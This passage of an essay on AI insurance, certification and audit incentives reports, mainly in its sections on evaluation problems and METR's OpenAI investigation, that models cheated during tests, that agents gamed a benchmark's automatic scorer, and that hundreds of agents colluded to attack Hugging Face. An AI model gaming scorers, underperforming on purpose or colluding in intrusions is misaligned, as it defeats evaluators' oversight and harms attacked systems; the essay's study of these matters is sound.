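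Finally, if no insurer will sell the cover, the bank has to drop the clause or do without an agent. It might well drop the clause. Large companies already accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because otherwise they would have to go without the technology.

### Exclusions and dedicated policies in late 2026

American insurers are preparing to end silent cover. Many use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions for generative AI that the office has offered since January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general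 liability policies. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

These exclusions would matter little if the bank's agent leaked account details, because companies can still insure against privacy breaches with a separate cyber policy. They could matter a lot to the vendor of the hospital's diagnostic assistant if its product counted as generative AI, because a missed tumour can lead to a claim for bodily injury.

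More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, mostly these three, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026. But approval only gives insurers the option to add an exclusion when a policy is renewed, so the figures don't measure how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that by October, brokers were urging businesses to check their policies.

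Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A safety certificate does not help a company under such wording, because the exclusion applies no matter how careful the company is.

Exclusions could still increase demand for verification by pushing companies towards policies written for AI, whose insurers often want to know how a system performs. CSIS describes several:

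| Policy | What it covers | Known limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on a measure such as an error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
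| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million; requires AIUC-1 certification |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU AI Act | Excludes companies that only use another firm's AI service |

The bank's vendor has a strong reason to want such a policy because it can recover little from its model supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except on intellectual-property claims. If the vendor pays £50,000 a year for its model and a fault in that model costs it £2 million, it could recover at most £50,000 under terms like these.

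These limits are far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce standards and review incidents because the developers' own money would be at stake. Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, the company that has gone furthest in tying insurance to a certificate.

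### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco startup that launched the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. The standard has about 50 requirements in six areas, which Sigman (2026) sets out in *What is AIUC-1*:

- **Data and privacy:** rules for customer data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training.
- **Security:** adversarial testing, access controls, and defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.
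- **Safety:** outside testing, monitoring, and human review of harmful outputs.
- **Reliability:** tests for invented facts and for unauthorised use of tools.
- **Accountability:** named owners, formal approvals, plans for failures, and checks on suppliers.
- **Society:** guardrails against cyberattacks and threats to national security.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, then helps the company fix them. Next it attacks the agent with test scenarios. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, that evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit is annual.

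AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 to what the bank wants to know, because someone tests the agent itself. It also leads directly to safety work, since a company has to fix the gaps before it can pass.

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, became the first company to get insurance through the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says the policy can cover an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, but its announcement doesn't include the premium, exclusions or failure counts. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still plausibly fail about one in 140 similar attacks, so this is too few tests to support a claim of one leak in 10,000 attempts.

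ElevenLabs estimates that companies building agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards certification. One customer finished in four weeks. This could make certification much cheaper for a small vendor whose supplier is already certified.

Many of the certificate's holders advertise being the first in their field to earn it. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) calls UiPath the first certified enterprise automation platform. Gustafsson's *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (2026) and Harvey's *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026) make similar claims for coding and legal work, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports another in November from BlackLine, a finance software company. KPMG also has a certified agent and lists the coding company Cursor and the customer-service company Fin as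 other holders. Being first has some marketing value that later applicants in the same field won't get.

Harvey says legal teams were asking who had validated its system, and Lovable hopes customers will trust it with more sensitive work. Both are reasons for a company to get certified even if it doesn't buy insurance.

### Who checks the certifier?

AIUC has a financial interest at almost every stage. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor seeking certification chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Sigman, who describes the standard favourably, works at Schellman, the first authorised auditor. The British standards body BSI also offers audits of a company's operational controls for AIUC-1.

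Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

The strength of that reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose a certifier earns £50,000 from a vendor, and passing the vendor's weak agent adds £200,000 to expected insurance claims. If the certifier pays all the claims, it should fail the agent. If other insurers pay 90% of them, the certifier's expected loss is £20,000, so it gains by passing the agent. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC has said that other insurers back its policies, but that doesn't show how they share the losses. And when a certified company buys no insurance from AIUC, AIUC has no claims to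 pay.

In October 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's name may make buyers more willing to accept the certificate, but AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance.

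### Why insurers may exclude a risk instead of pricing it

To reward a safer vendor, an insurer has to estimate how much less that vendor will cost it in claims, but it has little data to use. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". The amounts in known cases also vary widely. False statements by AI systems cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google in another.

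The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and found that it failed three, including information asymmetry and maximum possible loss. (Allen's paper gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.) An audit can reduce the information asymmetry, but it does less to limit the maximum loss, because thousands of companies may depend on the same model. If a fault in that model led 1,000 insured companies to claim £10 million each, insurers would owe £10 billion, even if every company had passed an audit that missed the fault.

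In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that insurers can estimate such losses in advance. The US government has required them for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could help insurers price a catastrophe, but they would still need to know how much less likely a certified vendor is to cause one.

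Cyber insurance also went through a period of exclusions before a separate market developed, and the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI insurance to do the same. The evidence that cyber insurance made companies safer is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security across many businesses. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced. The study is better evidence than the essay. If AI insurance develops the same way, many vendors could get insured without a serious audit.

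Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for independent assurance eventually, but says assurance has to develop further first. Insurers need trustworthy tests before they can base prices on them, but testers need paying customers to develop those tests. AIUC is trying to solve this by building the test and the insurance together, which is also why it has so many conflicts of interest.

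Partnership on AI adds that insurance will mainly address legal liability. If the bank's agent gives thousands of account holders slightly bad advice and nobody sues, a liability insurer pays nothing and has little reason to ask for a test of the advice.

### Allen's proposals

Allen makes four recommendations to American policymakers:

1. Build a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and mandatory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
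2. Bring state and federal regulators together to decide how broad exclusions should be, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, to pay out only after private insurance and an industry-funded pool.
4. License independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards they would use.

The fourth would do most to connect insurance with verification. Allen suggests that California's insurance commissioner could, without any new law, encourage insurers to offer lower premiums or restored cover to verified systems. Connecticut has already authorised a voluntary pilot that will license up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. Fathom, which developed this licensing model, funded Allen's paper. An incident database has broader support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that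 insurers can regulate AI.

The second recommendation could also affect vendors quickly. Once a policy explicitly excludes AI, the bank's vendor can no longer rely on silent cover and has to look for a policy that covers its AI agent.

### What investors ask for

Investors could read an AI vendor's incident logs and test results during due diligence. They could also withhold funding until the vendor passed an outside audit. A lender could write a similar condition into a loan, with the right to demand early repayment if the borrower lost its certificate.

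When he launched AVERI, Brundage suggested that funds investing billions of dollars in AI developers might insist on independent safety audits. There is little public evidence that any financing or loan in 2025 or 2026 depended on such an audit, although the terms are usually confidential and some investors may have asked for one privately.

Investors have put money into verification itself. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG, with Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other backers. They were betting that companies would want certificates and insurance, but this doesn't show that investors refuse to fund developers that have neither.

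Gaps in insurance give investors a reason to care about safety. Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money to pay for future settlements, so shareholders could bear losses that an insurer would cover in another industry. But a large investor can often question staff and inspect documents itself, so it may see no need for a public certificate. If many funds want to invest in the same developer, a fund that insists on an audit may also lose its place to one that doesn't.

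Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a fund owns a vendor worth £5 million, and a £100,000 audit would lower the chance of a ruinous data leak from 2% to 1%. The audit saves the fund an expected £50,000, so it isn't worth buying for that alone. If the leak would also do £50 million of uncompensated harm to account holders, the audit prevents another £500,000 of expected losses, but the fund gets none of that benefit.

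A lender may be more cautious than a shareholder because it earns the same interest however fast the vendor grows, but can lose the whole loan if the vendor fails. Audit requirements may therefore be more likely to appear in loan agreements than in share purchase agreements.

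## Whether a certificate separates safe sellers from unsafe ones

A lender that demands a certificate assumes that careless vendors will find it harder to get than careful ones. But careless vendors may want the certificate most and get it easily. Auditors may go easy on vendors to keep them as clients, and even an honest auditor may use a test that misses important faults. Economists have measured all of these problems in older markets, and some of the problems have already appeared in AI.

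### Online trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without such seals. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see which forms led to junk mail, and installed the programs it found to check them for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

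| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the privacy seal of a rival, BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

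Certified sites also tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a statistically significant gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It reportedly revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. Its rules didn't cover spyware or limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow them all and still send its users large amounts of junk mail. In the earlier example of safe and unsafe AI systems, unsafe sellers began to apply once their chance of passing exceeded about 19%. Untrustworthy websites probably had a much better chance than that of passing TRUSTe's review.

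TRUSTe replied that one of the four certified sites Edelman had named as untrustworthy was on its customer list by mistake and had never displayed the seal, but removing that site barely changes the result. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This objection is stronger, because SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe had never promised to check. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so Edelman's comparison is the relevant one for them.

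Buyers should eventually ignore a worthless seal, and sellers should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users were slow to learn and kept judging it by its respectable early members. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the table's figure because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. An AI certificate could decline in the same way if well-known companies earn it first and the certifier then relaxes its checks to attract more customers.

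BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A smaller share of its certified sites than of uncertified sites were untrustworthy, but there were only three such sites among them, so the difference could be due to chance. Strictness also kept the programme small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones.

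### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Hiring qualified auditors does not by itself prevent false reports. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. The auditors need relevant degrees, must renew their certification every two years, and can lose it if they file inaccurate reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites factories and auditors who said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than proper measurements cost, so some auditors were probably making up their figures.

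The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. According to 3ie, which helped fund the work, 233 of them joined a new system, while the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
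- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a factory's pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

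The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment did not change the legal limits, so the factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them.

This is unusually direct evidence that better verification can lead firms to do the equivalent of AI safety work. It also suggests that verification won't have this effect when customers ignore the results. If a bank asks for an audit report but never reads it, an honest audit gives the vendor no more reason to fix its agent than a dishonest one would.

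The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the study can't show which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Fast and cheap SOC reports

The accountants who write SOC 2 reports on companies' data controls face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, because the client chooses and pays them. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described accountants' growing concern about companies that sell software for preparing these reports. The software can save time by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. But dozens of sellers now promise results within weeks or even hours, and some refer clients to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports.

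Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said some firms' SOC 2 reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien and the other critics in the article work for firms that compete with cheaper firms. The software companies respond that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible.

A more serious accusation followed in March. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The whistleblower's post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions. Delve denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate. Similar wording across reports does not prove fraud, since SOC 2 reports follow a standard format.

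The AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC reports, responded to the wider problem through peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the institute's new guidance to reviewers, issued in May. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unrealistically short timelines, may compare about five of a firm's reports. If they contain identical risk assessments and tests, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. From June, the AICPA also planned to contact reviewers before they inspected firms that do SOC 2 work.

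These measures correct firms more than they punish them. Zeltser, writing in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, knows of no firm disciplined for lax examinations.

A vendor can also get a flattering report from an honest auditor. Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which systems the report covers, so it can leave out the weakest ones. The vendor can also choose a period that avoids a known problem. The bank would have to read the report closely to notice either. If its contract requires only "a SOC 2 report", the cheapest one meets the requirement, and vendors that pay for a thorough examination get nothing extra for it.

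### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A certifier also has to decide what to measure. eBay gives its better sellers a Top-Rated Seller badge, which appears in search results. It used to award the badge largely on buyers' ratings, but sellers could lose it through no fault of their own, for example when a courier strike delayed a parcel. eBay therefore replaced most of the ratings with its own records, such as tracking data on shipping times and the number of claims that sellers left unresolved.

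Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) found in *Designing Quality Certificates* that sellers improved on eBay's new measures but also learned to aim just above the cut-off. Buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in parts of the market where eBay's measures agreed more closely with buyers' own reports. Sales also seem to have shifted towards large sellers.

Fewer than 1% of buyers looked up the more detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages, the researchers told Sifat and Alam in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*. Buyers of AI may likewise look for a certificate without reading the report behind it. The researchers advise platforms to watch for sellers who aim at the threshold, check whether quality is falling in areas the platforms don't measure, and change the criteria when it is.

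An AI vendor could respond to a test in the same way. Suppose a bank's agent leaks account details in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and gives wrong advice in 200. A certificate allows no more than 10 leaks and does not cover advice. The vendor moves its engineers to the leaks, which fall to 9, while wrong advice rises to 300. The agent now passes, but it makes 309 mistakes instead of 220. Customers may still be better off if leaks do much more harm than bad advice, but the bank can't tell from the certificate whether they are.

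The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

AI evaluations have other problems that shipping records don't, one of which is that a model can cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during tests. The review caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence in its results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so the company whose model was being tested supplied some of the evidence.

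Tests can also contain mistakes. ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, included some tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. When OpenAI ran it in July 2026, many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer and worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. METR believes the scorer would have accepted those answers, so a high score could have meant that a model was good at cheating.

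A laboratory that tests a model over the internet usually has to send its questions to the developer, which could then train the model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, published in August, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see. The auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process. Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to game, but it doesn't help if the test covers the wrong risks.

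### METR's investigation of OpenAI

Those ExploitGym runs led to one of the summer's intrusions into outside systems, when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that work in unusual detail.

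METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run AI models that analysed the agents' records. Stan pointed out that the model METR used for this came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

The credits are a fairly weak reason to doubt the findings. METR could not pay salaries with them, whereas Enron's auditor could lose its consulting fees by being too strict. The findings were also unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

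But the credits are valuable to METR. It relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to raise more money or do less work.

OpenAI's control over the investigation matters more. The company set the dates that METR could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation, one of them at OpenAI's request. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went, or whether the planned fixes would prevent another attack.

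OpenAI was also generous in some respects. When METR pointed out gaps in the records, OpenAI invited the team back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and reported that it had not.

METR acknowledges another conflict of interest besides the credits. It relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to do the work even if a charity had paid the $400,000, so a legal right of access would do more for its independence than another source of money.

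Customers could also read too much into the investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. A bank that wants to know whether OpenAI has fixed the problem needs other evidence. METR has also been careful about the word "audit". An older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

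### Who counts as an auditor?

The White House commitment leaves the terms of independent assessments largely to the companies. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that it does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm to examine controls it had helped the company design.

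Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Schellman sells audits, so it would probably gain customers if the White House adopted these standards. It might also gain if the standards kept out newer competitors, including research groups that understand AI models better than accountants do. Desai partly addresses this concern by arguing that good assurance needs expertise in both auditing and AI.

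The objection is sound despite that interest, because anyone can check that the commitment lacks the definitions. It is less clear whether professional standards would solve the problem. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, licences and limits on how long they could serve a client, yet 29% of their audits falsely reported compliance. SOC 2 examiners are licensed accountants, but the AICPA has had to warn reviewers about firms that produce identical reports.

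### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the client | The developer may still control access to its systems |
| Assigned auditors | A developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor | There may be too few qualified auditors to assign |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't sell audits | Developers can still choose the most lenient accredited firm |
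| Re-checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | Repeating a bad test gives another bad result |
| Liability | Careless auditors may have to pay for the harm | Many victims never find out or never sue |

The pooled-funding plan in Tech Policy Press would have each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. If all six companies that signed the White House commitment paid $10 million each, the fund would have $60 million. That could pay for up to 60 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the minimum cost given by Brundage and colleagues. The companies can afford this, but they may be less willing to give up choosing their assessors.

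Random assignment of auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can test a frontier model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, whereas many firms in Gujarat could measure a factory's waste water. A fund could still pick at random from a short list of qualified auditors, leaving out any that had recently worked for the developer.

Re-checks are probably the cheapest addition. If repeating the main tests costs £20,000 and the fund re-checks one audit in five, the average cost is £4,000 per audit. But re-checks deter dishonesty only if auditors who fail them face a penalty that outweighs the profit from leniency. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client who will bring the auditor £30,000 in future profit. If one report in five is re-checked and re-checks always catch false reports, the auditor must stand to lose more than £150,000 when caught for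 honesty to be more profitable. If re-checks catch only half of false reports, the figure is £300,000.

False reports about AI are also harder to catch than false reports about pollution. If an agent leaks account details once in 10,000 attempts, one honest laboratory could easily find no leaks in 20,000 attempts while another finds four. A regulator could not fairly punish the first laboratory on that evidence. Re-checks would work better if the original auditor kept full records, so that a second auditor could look for missing tests or mislabelled results. The second auditor would also need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then.

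Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. When he wrote, TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certificates, so a user who trusted the seal and suffered harm had little hope of compensation. Similar lawsuits against rating agencies and auditors have had mixed results. Liability could also lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest developers, or to word their conclusions so vaguely that nobody can prove them wrong.

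Rules for auditors also depend on officials to enforce them, and enforcement can change quickly. *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Drop Sharply in 2025* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission began 10 actions against accounting and auditing firms in 2025, down from 31 in 2024. Dishonest firms therefore had less reason to fear enforcement, though the drop does not show whether auditors behaved better or worse.

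The best-supported of these remedies is the combination of assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks, which was tested in the Gujarat experiment. California's SB 813 starts with accreditation, which has the weakest record when used alone. The state also plans to remove auditors who break the rules, but this would help only if someone checks their work often enough to catch them.

Large buyers can arrange testing without waiting for a law. A group of banks could choose a laboratory, agree on the faults that matter most to them, and require every vendor seeking their business to pay the same fixed fee into a shared account. The laboratory would answer to the banks. It could repeat some tests after each major update and replace any that vendors had learned to pass without making their agents safer.

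## How much of the benefit of safety the investing firm keeps

A company that makes its product safe rarely keeps the whole benefit, even when an honest audit proves the product is safe. Customers may have fewer accidents without paying more, and people who never deal with the company may be safer too. If the company's share is too small, it won't do safety work whose total benefit would justify the cost.

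### A model provider and its competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this problem in a supply chain where one company provides a language model to several client firms that compete for the same consumers. The clients might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The clients bear the fines or reputational damage from such accidents. The provider doesn't, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

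The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and compete.

A client's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety examples from the provider (the model's original safety counts as one), and k is the number the client adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's data transfers to the client's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples are worth 10 of the client's. The accident cost that would remain even with perfect training is a, the extra accident cost when the total in brackets is 1 is b, and β describes how quickly that extra cost falls as data accumulates. Gordon and Loeb's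 older model of computer security spending uses the same kind of formula.

A client adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Its total, including what it gets from the provider, is then

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of one of the client's examples and A is the profit the client loses when its unit cost rises by 1. A is larger when the market is larger. It also depends on the number of clients and on γ, which measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

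### Why clients can spend too much

Suppose there are four clients with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, an example costs a client £10, and bA is £50,000. Each client then aims for a total of √(50,000/10), or about 71 examples. That is √2 times the 50 examples that would maximise the joint profit of the provider and its clients.

Competition can make safety work worthwhile for one client but not for the industry as a whole. At 50 examples, accidents cost a client £1,000 in profit. Going up to 71 examples costs £207 and saves the client £293. But half of that £293 is profit taken from rivals, because a client with lower costs can sell more at their expense. The industry gains only about £146, which is less than the £207 cost.

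The clients overinvest only by the standard of industry profit. Other standards give different answers:

| Goal | Best total per client |
|---|---|
| Joint profit of the provider and clients | 50 |
| Each client's own profit (the market outcome) | 71 |
| Joint profit plus consumers' gains from their purchases | 75 |
| The same, minus accident harm to consumers that nobody compensates | 100 |

The last row assumes that this harm is as large as the accident costs clients bear and falls with more data in the same way. On that assumption, the market provides less safety than is best for the public but more than would maximize the industry's profits. Tsoy notes that counting harm to consumers doesn't always raise the ideal level of safety. If training can't prevent much of the harm, making the AI cheaper to use may increase its use and therefore the number of accidents.

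More competition doesn't necessarily increase safety either. With eight clients instead of four, each would earn less and aim for a total of only 58, which is still well above the 32 that maximises joint profit in the larger industry.

### Why the provider can spend too little

Suppose the provider's examples cost £1 each, ρ is 0.5, and clients pay a flat subscription. The provider's bargaining power, φ, is also 0.5, so it gets half of what a client gains from using the model. The provider will collect 100 examples, but the best number for the industry is 400.

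Going from 100 to 400 examples would cost the provider £300. The data would then replace 20 of each client's own examples instead of 10, saving the four clients another £100 each, or £400 in total. But the provider can raise its fees by only half that amount, £200, so it doesn't collect the extra data. In general, it collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the number that would be best for the industry, where φ is the share of the savings it captures. Here that multiple is 0.5², or a quarter. If clients paid for each unit of text instead of a subscription, the provider would collect only about 77 examples, because such fees discourage use and leave it with less of the gain.

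The clients would be better off paying the provider together for the extra 300 examples, but each bargains alone and would benefit from data the others had paid for.

The one-quarter figure applies only while clients also invest. While they do, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because clients bring the total up to 71 anyway. Real clients can't always make up the shortfall. A small vendor that can't retrain its supplier's model may have to accept whatever faults the supplier leaves in it.

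The model also assumes that clients know how much safety work the provider has done before they agree on a fee. In practice, they may need outside verification to know this. Even with perfect verification, the provider in the example would get only half of what its safety work saves clients.

### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

The same example shows how differently various policies would work:

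| Policy | Total per client | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Clients must reach 60 | 71, as before | Nobody |
| Clients must reach 75 | 75 | Consumers gain, but industry profit falls |
| The provider must collect 400 examples | 71, as before | The provider loses £100 and the clients together gain £200 |
| Fines double b | 100 | The companies' profits fall |
| The government pays half of clients' data costs | 100 | The government pays £1,900 |

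Requiring the provider to collect more data makes the industry more efficient but not safer, because clients respond by collecting less. Safety would rise only if the provider had to collect more than about 5,000 examples, enough to meet the clients' target of 71. Minimum standards and fines that are too strict could lead clients to stop using the model or drive the provider out of business. Subsidies avoid that problem but use public money.

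Tsoy assumes that audits catch every violation and that fines are large enough to deter them. Real audits can be much less reliable, as they were in Gujarat. The model also treats clients as identical, and none of them can use AI to drive the others out of business. It covers frequent, limited errors such as toxic language or bad advice, not catastrophes. The formulas are assumptions, not estimates from company data, so real clients are unlikely to overinvest by exactly √2. The general point that a provider underinvests when it keeps only part of the gain doesn't depend on those numbers.

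### How a weak standard can reduce safety

In another model, a minimum standard can make products less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each one's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50.

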